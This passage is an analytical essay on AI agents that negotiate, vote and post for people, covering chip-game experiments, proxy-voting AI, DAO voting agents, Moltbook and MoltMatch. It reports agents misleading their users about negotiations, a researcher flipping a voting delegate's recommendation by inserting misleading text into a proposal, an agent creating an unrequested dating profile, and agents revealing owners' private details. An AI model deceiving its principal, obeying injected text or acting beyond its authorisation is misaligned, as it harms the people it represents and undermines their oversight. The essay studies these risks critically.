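Only the delegate seemed to improve results, by about 16% over the groups without AI, but the evidence is suggestive at best. The improvement is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after correcting for the three forms of help tested. The groups without AI also came from the earlier study, so other differences between the two sets of players could have affected the comparison.

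People were more willing to delegate than their stated preferences suggested. When they had a delegate, they let it make nearly half their offers, a larger share than they made with the coach's help. They used all three forms much less when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, and less still as the game went on.

### Gains for people who didn't use it

Players who never used the delegate to make an offer also seemed to benefit from being in a game where others could. Their individual scores averaged 0.218, which was 21.6% higher than the 0.179 average for players in the groups without AI. Players who used the delegate in the same games averaged slightly less, at 0.201.

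Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate acted as a "market maker" by proposing bolder trades that left both sides better off, which improved the offers available to everyone. If they are right, a person who hands her decisions to an agent gives up control partly for other people's benefit, and there is less reason to worry that agents will enrich the people they represent at the expense of people without one.

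However, the increase isn't statistically significant (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction), and the players had chosen whether to use the delegate. Good bargainers, who would have scored well anyway, may have preferred to play without it. The adviser's games also suggest self-selection. They had almost as many accepted offers made with AI, and those offers were nearly as good, but players who ignored the adviser gained nothing. Zhu and colleagues accept that self-selection probably explains at least part of the result, and say that a future experiment should require some players to delegate.

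### The price of keeping the decision

Because all three forms used the same model, Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference in results to a "human filter". Players who asked an adviser for offers changed 29% of them, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31% of players with a coach changed their offer after hearing its comments, and when deciding whether to accept a trade, players stuck to their first choice 96% of the time.

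But the filter doesn't fully explain the results. Accepted offers that players made with the adviser created an average of 3.20 points of value for the two traders, compared with 3.29 for the delegate's, so people's changes can't have lowered their value much. The gap was larger for offers that players made without any help, which created 3.11 points in the delegate's games and 2.68 in the adviser's. A filter on the AI's suggestions can't directly explain that gap. Groups with a delegate also scored about 0.62 in total, slightly more than the 0.595 that agents reached without humans. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that results always improve as people do less.

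The design also put the adviser and the coach at a disadvantage. The model took more than ten seconds to respond, and a player had only 60 seconds for an offer. The delegate could act as soon as it was ready, while a player with an adviser or coach had to read the response and decide in the time left. Some players may have ignored good advice because they were in a hurry.

If the 16% is nevertheless right, keeping the decision cost people only around 65 cents in this game, where the average bonus was $4.50. Zhu and colleagues think the main reason people kept it is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software that they have seen make mistakes or can't adjust. But nobody had told the players how well the agent played, and it is sensible for people to prefer advice when they don't know whether an agent is any good and can't veto what it does. Keeping the decision may also cost more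 now, because today's models are much stronger than the one in the experiment.

The chip game was also unusually favourable to delegation because the experimenters decided what every chip was worth to each player. The delegate had no personal tastes to misunderstand, so human checks could slow it down or make its offers more timid but were unlikely to correct it. The agents in Project Swap misjudged nearly four in ten pairs of books, so a person's objections would often have been right. The benefit of keeping a decision therefore depends on how much a person knows that her agent doesn't. She could easily tell her agent not to buy a second snowboard, but would struggle to judge whether $38 was a poor price for a broken bike.

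Staying involved in a negotiation can raise a person's earnings. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations in which another language model played the user. When one side's agent could consult its user and needed consent for the final deal, that side earned 13.7% more on average than when the agent worked from a written description alone. A conversation before the negotiation produced about half the gain on its own, and there was no gain when the user answered every question with "I'll leave it to you".

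The gains were largest in contests over a single price or sum of money, where holding out helps. A user made no significant difference in the two games where players divided several kinds of goods and valued them differently. Those games resemble the chip game, because success depends on finding trades that suit both sides. So the two studies may not conflict, since human involvement may help in refusing a bad price but add little to finding a complicated exchange. Real people might behave differently from the simulated users, though, and any gain for one side in a contest over one price is a loss for the other.

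People who were consulted also had to rely on what their agents told them. In 14.3% of the games with a user, the agent misled that user at least once, usually by misreporting the negotiation. One agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming that the seller wouldn't go lower, though the seller had never said so. The rate varied from 1.6% for one OpenAI model to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal. A person with a poor agent might therefore get both worse prices and a less reliable account of the negotiation. Her approval would then be a weak safeguard unless she could see the other side's offers.

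Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent makes deals on its own but holds each one briefly so that the person it represents can veto it. They warn that someone who feels obliged to check every deal would lose the benefit of delegating. Other kinds of approval and spending limits have the same problem.

### Favours between people who will meet again

Players without AI tended to propose small, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which limited their earnings. The delegate avoided these offers. But Zhu and colleagues argue that an even swap also shows good faith and invites the other person to be fair in return, and that people who will deal with each other for years need ways to do this. In their view, the delegate increases short-term gains by suppressing the "social feedback loops" that keep cooperation from breaking down later.

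The experiment doesn't test this argument about its results. The players were strangers identified by animal names who met for one session and had no reason to build a reputation. They also didn't know when an offer came from software, so they may have given a person credit for it. Zhu and colleagues think the benefits to other players could disappear if everyone knew, because people might become more guarded. To find out, researchers would need to have groups bargain repeatedly over weeks and tell some of the groups which offers come from agents.

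The man who didn't want his colleagues to think of him as a haggler had a reason of this kind. He could put it in his instructions so that his agent could be polite on his behalf. But feedback has to reach the person as well as the agent. If the resident's agent let a neighbour have a parking space cheaply, the neighbour might feel he owed her a favour that she didn't know she had done.

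## AI delegates that vote for shareholders and token holders

One vote among thousands almost never changes the result, so many people who have a vote don't use it. Low turnout is a chronic problem at company meetings and in online bodies run by the holders of a digital token, and people have built or proposed AI delegates for both. Someone whose delegate votes for her learns very little from the result about how well it served her, whereas someone whose agent sells her bicycle can at least see the price.

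Shareholders can usually vote on a company's directors, its executives' pay and proposals from other shareholders. When people invest through a fund, the fund's manager generally casts these votes instead. Managers have thousands of meetings to cover, so for decades they have bought recommendations from two advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis. The political scientist Andrew Hall, in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, puts the two firms' share of the market at over 90%. He cites research suggesting that an ISS recommendation might move a vote by 20 percentage points.

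Some fund managers now let investors choose a policy for voting their part of the fund's shares. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 2% of eligible investors took part in a pilot by Vanguard. Vanguard (2026) says participation has grown more than sixfold, to over half a million investors. These investors choose from a menu of ready-made policies, but they cannot decide how to vote on individual proposals.

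The online bodies are decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO keeps its rules and money in programs on a blockchain, which is a shared public record. People who hold the DAO's token vote on what to do with the rules and money, and their votes usually count in proportion to the tokens they hold. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) reports that turnout is often well below 10% of members and that a few large holders dominate. The paper covers 3,383 proposals from eight major DAOs, which between them lend money, run exchanges and hold large reserves. The median proposal drew 145 voters, and a quarter drew about ten or fewer.

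### What JPMorgan's system does

*New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, January 2026) cites a newspaper report that JPMorgan's asset managers were dropping proxy advisory firms. An internal AI platform called Proxy IQ would analyse more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers. In a company memo quoted by Banking Dive, the bank said that because of AI it no longer needed outside data or recommendations for American votes.

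The system has been fully implemented for votes at American companies since 1 April 2026, according to Mary Callahan Erdoes's *Letter to Shareholders* (2026). Erdoes, who heads the bank's asset and wealth management division, calls it "Proxy Voting powered by SpectrumIQ", after the bank's investment software.

The AI assesses company filings, gathers data and summarises research, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). The report puts the asset management arm's equity holdings at about $1.3 trillion. Hall overstates both the AI's role and the amount by describing this as AI voting for $7 trillion in assets. The $7 trillion is everything the division looks after for clients, including cash and bonds, which rarely carry votes.

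People still decide the votes at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, according to its *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026). Committees of senior staff from the investment, legal, compliance and risk departments approve the guidelines each year. Some guidelines fix the vote in advance, and staff who want to depart from one must have their reasons reviewed and recorded. Others, such as those on executive pay and most environmental and social proposals, call for a case-by-case decision. Outside services still vote in some cases, such as when the bank has a conflict of interest.

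How much the staff decide depends on how closely they read. In 2025 the bank voted on 100,672 proposals worldwide, and its stewardship team had 31 members at the end of the year. That is more than 3,000 proposals per member, although portfolio managers and analysts share the work and many of the votes are routine. For American companies, staff now review only in-house research, so they have no outside report that might mention something the AI left out. They are in a similar position to the official who reads a model's summary of a public consultation.

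Even with a perfect summary, Proxy IQ wouldn't be an AI representative of the bank's clients. Clients authorise the bank to vote for them, and the bank votes for what it judges to be in their long-term interests, mainly the value of their shares. This is close to what Pitkin called the independence view. The guidelines list it as a potential conflict of interest when a client wants a vote that doesn't fit the bank's policies.

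JPMorgan sometimes votes both for and against the same proposal, as it did 2,198 times in 2025. When Goldman Sachs asked shareholders to approve its executives' pay, some of JPMorgan's portfolio managers voted in favour because the company risked losing its chief operating officer. Others voted against because they were more concerned about a large award to the chief executive. The split came from the managers' own disagreement and did not depend on what their clients thought.

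A critic quoted in Net Zero Investor's *AI and proxy voting* worries that handing subjective decisions to AI will blur who is accountable for them, and points out that the bank's European clients may hold very different views from its American ones. The guidelines partly answer the first concern by naming the responsible committees and officers. The second applied just as much when ISS gave the advice. The change of adviser has made little difference to clients' influence, which was already slight.

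### A delegate for every voter

Fulay and colleagues propose something closer to an AI representative. Each investor in a fund would answer questions about her views, and a language model would estimate how likely she was to support each proposal. The fund would then add up the estimates, weighted by money:

support = v₁π₁ + v₂π₂ + … + vₙπₙ

Here v is an investor's share of the money in the fund, and π is the estimated probability that she would vote yes. The fund could cast all its votes with the majority or split them in proportion. Investors would receive an explanation of each vote and could correct the agent for next time.

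Fulay and colleagues leave open whether the fund should round each estimate to a yes or a no before adding them up. Rounding can reverse the result. Suppose the people who own 60% of a fund each have an estimated 55% chance of supporting a proposal, and the people who own the other 40% each have a 10% chance. Without rounding, support is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.37, or 37%, and the fund votes no. With rounding, the fund counts everyone in the first group as a yes and everyone in the second as a no, so support is 60% and the fund votes yes. If the probabilities are accurate, 37% is the better estimate of how the investors would have voted themselves. But the fund chooses the method, and no investor could detect its effect by checking her own agent.

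The Near Foundation, which supports the Near blockchain, has planned "digital twins" that learn how a DAO member would vote. Lane Rettig, a researcher there, described the plan in 2025 as a series of stages. The first agents would only advise, later ones would vote on behalf of groups of members, and eventually every member would have their own delegate. People would still make the largest decisions, such as major spending. Hall mentions Near as one of the organisations building such delegates, but Near planned to give every member a personal delegate only in the last stage.

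Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal AI stewards in a February 2026 post. He objected that people who delegate their votes to another person have no influence after they click the button. A steward would instead infer its user's preferences from her writing, her conversations and what she told it directly, and vote on her behalf. If it was unsure how she would vote and judged the issue important, it would give her the background and ask her.

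Asking when unsure is a sensible rule that would restore some of the control people lose through autonomous participation, but it works only if the agent can detect its own uncertainty. Fell's energy agents never answered "neither support nor oppose", although the people they represented sometimes did, and a steward with the same tendency would rarely ask.

Low turnout is the best argument for these delegates. If only 10% of a DAO's tokens vote and one voter holds 6%, that voter decides every question alone. If agents voted for everyone else, the same holder would have only 6% of the vote and would need to persuade others. Even mediocre agents might then leave small holders with more influence than they have today. But if the agents were all built on one model and tended to fall back on its opinions, much of the large holder's power would pass to the model.

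### How Hall changed his delegates' votes

Fulay and colleagues describe AI representatives as cheap, instantaneous, scalable and "incorruptible". Hall tested the last claim in his newsletter, Free Systems. He first worked with Claude to write an account of his views on how companies should be run, including a preference for transparency and a dislike of proposals that put ideology ahead of evidence. He then tested the delegate on a shareholder proposal that called on Microsoft to report on whether its AI products put human rights at risk. Someone with his views could plausibly have voted either way. The delegate recommended voting no, for reasons that Hall recognised as his own.

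He then added misleading text to the proposal, and the delegate told him to vote yes, although neither his views nor the action requested of Microsoft had changed. The tampering took Hall, who isn't a hacker, about ten minutes. He says that models often detect this kind of tampering, but not always.

The reversal is better evidence than the success, because Hall judged the successful answer himself after helping to write the delegate's account of him. The people in Fell's study similarly trusted agents they had helped to design. There was also only one proposal. But a single reversal is enough to show that a delegate's vote can depend on something other than what its principal wants, regardless of how well Hall thought it understood him.

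Hall's second delegate imitated the adviser ISS. He wrote instructions based on ISS's principles, gave the model 35 real shareholder proposals and compared its recommendations with ISS's. With the right instructions, they matched on more than 90% of the proposals. Small changes in wording, such as stressing "stakeholder accountability" instead of "long-term shareholder value", noticeably changed the agreement rate. If Hall chose the best wording by trying several on the same 35 proposals, the delegate would probably match ISS somewhat less often on new ones.

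This delegate was harder to sway than one without ISS's principles, but Hall still reversed its recommendation on a controversial proposal to Disney by adding a section to the text. He admits that the addition would look out of place in a real proposal.

The people who write the instructions for a delegate like this gain some control over its votes. They choose which principles it applies, and a phrase that seems harmless can settle a vote months later on a subject they never considered. Advisers and fund managers have always had this power. Written instructions may make it easier to see, since anyone can read a published guideline and argue with it more easily than with an analyst's private judgement. But readers can't easily tell which votes a change of phrase would alter. Hall suggests that companies warn users when a small change in a proposal's wording would flip a recommendation.

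AI delegates also give more control to the people who draft proposals. Drafters have always worded proposals to persuade, but to win over a million shareholders they have to find arguments that work on many different people. If most of those shareholders use delegates built on a few models, a drafter can privately test wordings on those models as often as necessary before submitting one. Hall imagines a Californian ballot measure in 2028 written this way. A phrase that worked on one model would move every delegate built on it in the same direction, like the one-sided errors in the example of the hundred residents.

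A delegate could resist some of this if it were instructed to ignore claims about who supports a proposal and consider only what the proposal would do. Hall recommends giving delegates this instruction and treating an AI as one adviser among several. He says he won't let his own delegate vote unsupervised again anytime soon. He discloses consulting income from Meta and from a16z crypto, the crypto arm of a venture capital firm.

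### Agreeing with the winners

Capponi and colleagues tested a voting agent, DAO-AI, on 3,383 proposals, far more decisions than Hall tested. The agent received each proposal along with the forum discussion, the votes so far, similar past proposals and market data, then chose an option and explained why. Its choice matched the final outcome 92.5% of the time, while people who had voted at least five times chose the winning option 76.6% of the time on average. Capponi and colleagues see this as evidence that the agent could serve as a "representative" of voters.

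The agent did almost as well, at 91.7%, when it had no access to the discussion or the voting so far, so it wasn't simply copying whichever option was ahead. But most votes were landslides, with the winning option receiving 99% of the voting power in the median proposal. On the 156 proposals where the winning option received 60% or less, the agent's choice matched the outcome only 54.2% of the time.

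The agent should therefore be compared with a very simple rule, such as always voting to go ahead. For company votes, the equivalent rule would be to oppose every shareholder proposal. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports 27.9% support for these proposals in 2026, so that rule would probably match most of the results.

A better score against outcomes still wouldn't show that the agent represented any voter's wishes. It was instructed to choose the option that would do most for the organisation's long-term growth, and it had no record of what any particular voter wanted. It would therefore cast the same vote for a holder who wanted quick profits as for one who wanted to keep risks low.

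When an agent backs the winning option more often than its voter does, that is a sign that it isn't voting as she would. Suppose a typical voter backs the winner on 76.6% of two-option proposals, and her agent backs it on 92.5% of the same proposals. They must vote differently on at least 15.9% of them, the difference between the two rates. A faithful agent would back the losing option as often as she does. If a voter always sided with the minority, an agent that matched every outcome would vote against her preference every time.

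The outcome of a token vote is also a poor guide to what most voters want. On the close proposals, an average of 67% of voters chose the same option as the agent, but they held only 45% of the voting power. If the agent is scored against outcomes, it is counted as wrong whenever it disagreed with the large holders and they won, even if most voters agreed with it.

One could defend DAO-AI as a trustee that votes for the good of the organisation instead of following its members' wishes, but it would then need to make better decisions than they do. Capponi and colleagues examined token prices around each vote. For most types of proposal, prices rose about half the time, whether the agent had backed the winning option or a different one, and this was close to the rate for the decisions people made. Since the agent agreed with nearly all of those decisions, the comparison provides little evidence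 of whose judgement was better.

### How much people would tell their agents

An agent that tries to follow a particular person needs information from her, and giving it takes effort. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how much people would choose to reveal. In the model, two people each have an agent, and both agents start with the same default guess about what people want. The more a person reveals, the further her agent's position moves from that default toward her real preference. The group's decision is the average of the two agents' positions.

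Each person wants a decision close to her preference but also wants to save effort. In Chen and colleagues' numerical examples, her total loss is

loss = (what she wants − the decision)² − ln(1 − a)

where a is the share of her preference that she reveals, from 0 to 1. The second part is the cost of revealing it. This cost starts at zero and grows without limit as a approaches 1, so nobody reveals everything.

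For a constructed example, let Alice and Bob decide how many days a week to close a street to cars. The agents' default is three days, and both people want six. If each reveals a share a, both agents ask for 3 + 3a days, and that is the decision. Alice stops revealing more when the benefit of a little more disclosure equals its cost:

3 × (3 − 3a) = 1 / (1 − a)

The solution is a = 2/3, which gives a decision of five days. Two people who agree completely get a result neither wants, because each relies partly on the other to do the explaining.

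If Bob instead wants no closures at all, the agents' opposing efforts cancel out and the decision stays at three days, which is three days from what each person wants. The condition becomes 3 × 3 = 1 / (1 − a), so both reveal 8/9 of their preferences. The result is the same as if they had spoken for themselves. Chen and colleagues call this competitive disclosure, because each person has to reveal more to stop the other from winning.

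A person can also benefit from revealing nothing to their agent. If Bob wants four days and Alice wants six, Bob does best by revealing nothing, while Alice reveals about 81% of her preference. The decision comes to about 4.2 days, whereas in person they would have settled on five. Bob gets a result closer to his wishes because his agent has no information about his preference and Alice's agent has only part of hers.

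The agents can still be worth using. In the first example, Alice and Bob are better off with them if the burden of taking part in person would be more than about 2.1 for each of them on the same scale. Chen and colleagues expect that better agents will need less explanation and so help people whose preferences are further from the default.

Chen and colleagues analyse only two people, but delegates would be most useful in large groups. Suppose twenty people all want the street closed for six days, and each agent has a twentieth of the influence. The first bit of disclosure then brings each person a benefit of 2 × 3 × 3 / 20 = 0.9 per unit, which is less than the burden of 1 per unit. Nobody tells their agent anything, so the software's default decides the outcome and the street closes for three days, even though all twenty people want six and all their agents take part.

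Real people won't follow these formulas exactly. The model assumes that they know the default and each other's wishes, and that they never lie to their agents, whereas someone who wanted six days might claim to want nine. People also explain their views for reasons other than winning. And a shareholder might spend an hour on a preference record that her agent uses for hundreds of votes, which makes the effort more worthwhile. But one person's stake is usually too small to justify the time, which is the same problem that keeps shareholders from voting now. Delegates reduce that time, but shareholders will still be tempted to leave the work to others.

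### Investor assemblies

The economists Luigi Zingales and Oliver Hart and the political theorist Hélène Landemore have proposed investor assemblies as a way to avoid this temptation without delegating to software. An assembly would bring together about 150 randomly selected investors to hear from experts, discuss the moral trade-offs that companies face, and write guidelines for the fund's manager to follow. Each member would have far more reason to study a question than an investor who is one of several million. Landemore also co-wrote the paper by Fulay and colleagues, which compares investor assemblies with delegating to software.

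Discussion could also change the members' minds, as in a citizens' assembly, whereas AI representatives would mostly add up separate opinions. Fulay and colleagues call the representatives delegates and the assembly members trustees, a distinction much like Pitkin's between the mandate and independence views. They see AI representatives as a complement to assemblies, at least until someone shows that software can reproduce the effect of discussion on a group.

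Assemblies also have weaknesses. They cost money and take up their members' time, powerful companies might try to influence them, and the people who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline. An investor who isn't selected has no more say than before, and her particular preferences, such as supporting climate proposals except in the industry she works in, may never come up. The organisers would also have to decide whether to give every investor the same chance of selection or to favour those with more money in the fund, since shareholders with more shares normally get more votes.

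An assembly could also easily end up on the wrong side of a closely divided question by chance. If 52% of a fund's investors favoured a policy, a random group of 150 would contain a majority for it only about two times in three. With 60% in favour, it would almost always contain one. But the assembly's random errors wouldn't favour the same side every time, unlike those of a million agents that share a default.

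The two ideas could be combined, with an assembly writing the guidelines and software applying them to each proposal. Investors would then have some power over the guidelines, which neither Proxy IQ nor DAO-AI gives them. The software would still have to interpret the guidelines, and Hall's tests suggest that small differences in wording could matter a great deal. Before approving the guidelines, the assembly could test them on a few hundred past proposals and rewrite any wording that led to a vote its members didn't intend.

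## Moltbook and MoltMatch, where agents run the accounts

Moltbook is a forum much like Reddit, except that AI agents write the posts, comment on them and vote them up or down, while people watch. Moltbook doesn't promise that these agents will vote as their users would, as the delegates that vote for shareholders and token holders are supposed to. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened the site in late January 2026. He built it with his own agent because he wanted bots to have somewhere to relax with other bots, according to *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026).

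Moltbook now belongs to Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram. Meta announced the purchase in March 2026 and hired Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). The site has grown much larger since it first drew publicity. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

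### What an agent does when its timer goes off

Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, a program that some Habermolt users also use to host theirs. It runs on the owner's computer and can read files, send messages and use other software. To sign an agent up for Moltbook, the owner sends it a link to a page of instructions, then posts on X (formerly Twitter) to confirm that the agent is theirs.

Following the instructions, the agent adds Moltbook to its heartbeat, the timer that wakes it. Willison (2026) shows in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that once at least four hours have passed since its last visit, the agent downloads a further file of instructions from Moltbook's website and follows it. Without asking its owner, it reads recent posts, then writes something, votes or does nothing until the next visit.

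Willison hoped the site's owner would never turn dishonest or get hacked, because whoever controls that file can give new orders to every agent that downloads it. The site's instructions also influence what agents write about. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site suggested agents share something they had helped their human with that day. Only about 2.5% of posts closely followed the site's suggestions, but these received 38 upvotes on average, compared with 8 for the rest.

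None of these instructions requires an agent to say what its owner thinks. Habermolt's agents must work from a record of their user's values, whereas a Moltbook agent may have only a short description of its own personality and whatever it has learned while doing other jobs. Owners can direct it more closely. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* suggests that their instructions range from letting the agent post whatever it likes to giving it a text to copy word for word.

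Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, measured how much agents resemble their owners by comparing the posts of 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X. The comparison used 43 features, such as topics, moral language and sentence length. The median correlation was only 0.067, and for values it was 0.043. Agents still resembled their own owners more than they resembled random users.

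The true resemblance is probably stronger than these figures suggest, because Luo and colleagues had at most ten posts from each owner and half the agents had posted no more than twice. They cite earlier work in which one person's writing style on two sites correlated at only 0.10 to 0.15. In the 29 pairs where agent and owner both took a clear political position, the correlation was 0.68. But a reader would still learn very little about the owner's opinions from a single post by the agent. Other agents' votes may weaken the link further. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research showing that agents shift towards the kind of content that gets upvoted.

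### Looking for people behind the posts

In Moltbook's first week, agents appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism, claim to be conscious and publish manifestos against humanity. Li wanted to know whether people had told them to. Outsiders couldn't see the owners' instructions, so Li looked at when the agents posted. An agent left to its timer should post at regular intervals, but the intervals will become irregular if its owner tells it to post whenever they have an idea.

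The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours has a coefficient of 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours has the same average gap but a coefficient of about 1.2. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

The results changed considerably between the first version of the study, dated 7 February 2026, and the latest one.

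| | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 10 days | 14 days |
| Posts an agent needed to be classified | 3 | 5 |
| Agents classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |
| In between | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |

The percentages in the latest version leave out the 82% of agents that had posted fewer than five times. In that version, Li also identifies the first account to post about each of six themes that attracted public attention. None of the themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, and three, including Crustafarianism and the claims of consciousness, began with accounts that posted irregularly. Li attributes the manifestos to people as well, because they became about one-seventh as common after a shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents. However, the first account to post a manifesto had a coefficient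 in the middle range.

### Why else timing might be irregular

Agents can post irregularly without any human steering. OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer, so an agent may stop whenever the owner closes their laptop. Agents may also find nothing worth posting about. In the constructed examples below, each agent wakes every four hours, and a person directs only the last one.

| What happens | Coefficient | Li's category |
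|---|---|---|
| The agent posts every time it wakes | 0 | Autonomous |
| The same, but the computer is off for 12 hours each night | 0.58 | In between |
| The agent posts about half the times it wakes, at random | 0.71 | In between |
| The agent posts every time, but the site shuts down once for 44 hours during ten gaps | 1.5 | Human-influenced |
| A person writes every post and schedules one every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |

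The fourth case matters most because Moltbook did shut down. Li reports that the site was offline for 44 hours after security researchers found that its database was open to anyone. The published method removes only gaps of less than a second. If Li treated the shutdown like any other gap between posts, an agent that posted at perfectly regular intervals before and after it would count as human-influenced even after 77 gaps, or about two weeks of posts. Between 7 and 10 February, after the site returned, 39.3% of agents looked autonomous, compared with 15.3% over the whole period. The shutdown may explain part of that difference, but the mix of agents also changed, and posting tends to look more regular over short periods.

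The same problem affects Li's main evidence for the method. The shutdown reset every agent's login, and Li expected the agents with attentive owners to return first. Of those that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall in the first version. But the shutdown left a very long gap in the record of any agent that had also posted before it, which would make the agent's timing look irregular whether or not a person was steering it. Elsewhere in the latest version, Li reports nearly the opposite, that 47.9% of agents looked autonomous in the days after the restart, and attributes this to agents on timers resuming before people did.

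The first version included supporting evidence from what agents wrote and who owned them. Accounts with irregular timing were somewhat more promotional and more often belonged to X accounts with no followers. In the latest version, these signals have almost no relationship with timing.

Luo and colleagues applied the same cut-off of 1 to their sample and flagged only 20.1% of agents. This doesn't contradict Li's 54.8%, because many agents in Luo's sample had posted too rarely to be flagged. Luo and colleagues also found that posts were spread almost evenly over the day and night, which they take as a sign of automation. But this pattern is for all the agents combined, so owners in many time zones could also produce it.

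People were still likely behind much of what became famous. Gal Nagli of Wiz, the company that found the security flaw, told Huamani that he could have posed as any agent on the site and edited any post. But the timing data can't show how many agents people steered. To find that out, researchers would need to test how often the method is right on a group of agents whose owners had agreed to record when they gave instructions.

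### Does an owner's influence survive the replies?

The first version of the study also reports that human influence faded quickly as agents replied to one another, with a half-life of 0.65 replies. The latest version replaces this with two figures, 0.58 for threads begun by human-influenced agents and 0.72 for those begun by autonomous ones. If h is the half-life, the share left after n replies is 0.5 to the power n/h:

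| Half-life | After one reply | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (first version, all threads) | 34% | 12% | 4% |
| 0.58 (latest version, human-influenced) | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 0.72 (latest version, autonomous) | 38% | 15% | 6% |

Li measured mainly the number of words, so this result doesn't show that an owner who sets an agent to argue for something has almost no effect on the conversation by the third reply. In the first version, human-influenced threads opened with an average of 108 words and shrank to 19 by the second level of replies. Autonomous threads, which had no human steering to lose, shrank from 113 words to 22, so the shrinking can't be a measure of lost steering. Replies on human forums are also usually shorter than the posts that start a discussion.

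In the latest version, Li presents the pattern as a tendency of AI conversations to become alike regardless of how they began. The curves don't fit even the word counts well. Human-influenced threads went from 119 words to 65 and then 16. About half the length remained after one reply, but the half-life implies 30%. Autonomous threads didn't shrink at the first reply. Only 267 threads were deep enough to include in the analysis.

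A better experiment would add a particular claim to randomly chosen opening posts and count how many replies at each level repeated it, disputed it or changed the subject. Ghafouri and Ferrara did something similar when they counted the details that remained after their game of telephone. The question may matter less on Moltbook, since about 94% of comments in the first version replied directly to a post rather than to another comment.

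### Steering by a few people

Four accounts wrote 131,399 (32%) of the 405,707 comments that Li collected from the first ten days, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts with a script, although the comments were more varied than one would expect from scripted accounts. The four accounts' share of comments later fell to 0.5%, and they wrote about 3% of the 3.86 million comments posted over the full fortnight.

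Ownership was also concentrated. The site listed more than 1.6 million agents in early February, but Wiz found only about 17,000 owners in its database. Nagli said he had used his own agent to register a million accounts. Most registered agents never posted, so they had little effect on the discussions, but the site had not prevented one person from registering large numbers of them.

Whoever ran the four accounts had a great deal of influence over Moltbook that day, but the people whose names were attached to the other agents may have had none. Suppose the town's hundred residents vote on the street closure through agents that do exactly what their owners tell them. The closure passes by 52 to 48. Then one opponent registers five more agents, and it fails by 53 to 52. A researcher would find a person behind every vote, but the majority lost because one resident had six votes. Pettit's requirement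 that control be individualised, with an equal share for each person, rules this out.

So a finding that people steered most agents would not show that the people represented were in control. Conversely, an agent that posts on a timer without asking anyone may be under its owner's control if it works from an accurate record of her views and she can see what it does and stop it. To judge who is in control, researchers would need to know who gave each instruction and whom the agent was supposed to represent, and they can't learn either from the gaps between posts.

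Most owners probably sent their agents to Moltbook out of curiosity, not to represent them. An agent does its owner little harm by praising a lobster religion the owner doesn't believe in, but it can do more by writing about the owner. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of agents had revealed sensitive details about their owners, such as their jobs, health or finances, that weren't in the agents' public profiles. The researchers couldn't see the owners' private instructions, so some owners may have approved of this. Agents that resembled their owners more closely were slightly more likely to reveal such details, which suggests that an agent that knows more about its owner needs stricter limits on what it may repeat.

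### A dating profile he hadn't asked for

In February 2026, Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners. Programmers built one version as an experiment, and the company Nectar AI later built another. In AFP's account, carried by the Taipei Times, a 21-year-old computer science student, Jack Luo, had set up an OpenClaw agent as a general assistant. He told it to join Moltbook and other platforms to see what it could do. It made him a profile on MoltMatch and began screening potential dates.

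The profile described the student as someone who would build a person a custom AI tool and then "take you on a midnight ride to watch the city lights". He told AFP that he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

The agent could do this without getting round any safeguard, because it was able to open accounts and its owner had told it to join other platforms. Although a dating site is literally another platform, authorisation depends on the kind of matter a person has agreed to hand over, and he had given no sign that his love life was included. Similarly, someone who lends a friend the keys to her flat and says "make yourself at home" hasn't agreed to let the friend rent out the spare room, even though the friend has the means to do it and could arguably cite her words in defence.

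Even though the student really was looking for love, he could still have wanted to decide when and where to look and how to describe himself. Like the agent in Project Deal that bought a second snowboard, his agent had some information about what he liked but hadn't checked whether he wanted it to act.

The student could certainly have given narrower instructions. But few people can list in advance everything that an agent with access to their computer might do, and he had given it a broad instruction because he was still finding out. An assistant that asks about every step may be useless, but an agent could be free to join a forum for bots and still have to ask before it presents its owner to strangers, or does anything in his name that concerns his health, money or relationships. Asking is little trouble when nothing is urgent. The student could have answered a question about a dating profile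 in a few seconds, before anyone saw it.

### People who never had an agent

AFP also looked at the most popular profiles on Nectar AI's version of the site. The third "most wanted" profile, "June Wu", had nine matches and used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. Chong told AFP that she had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. She called the discovery "really shocking" and wanted the profile taken down. AFP found at least one such case, which doesn't show how common they were.

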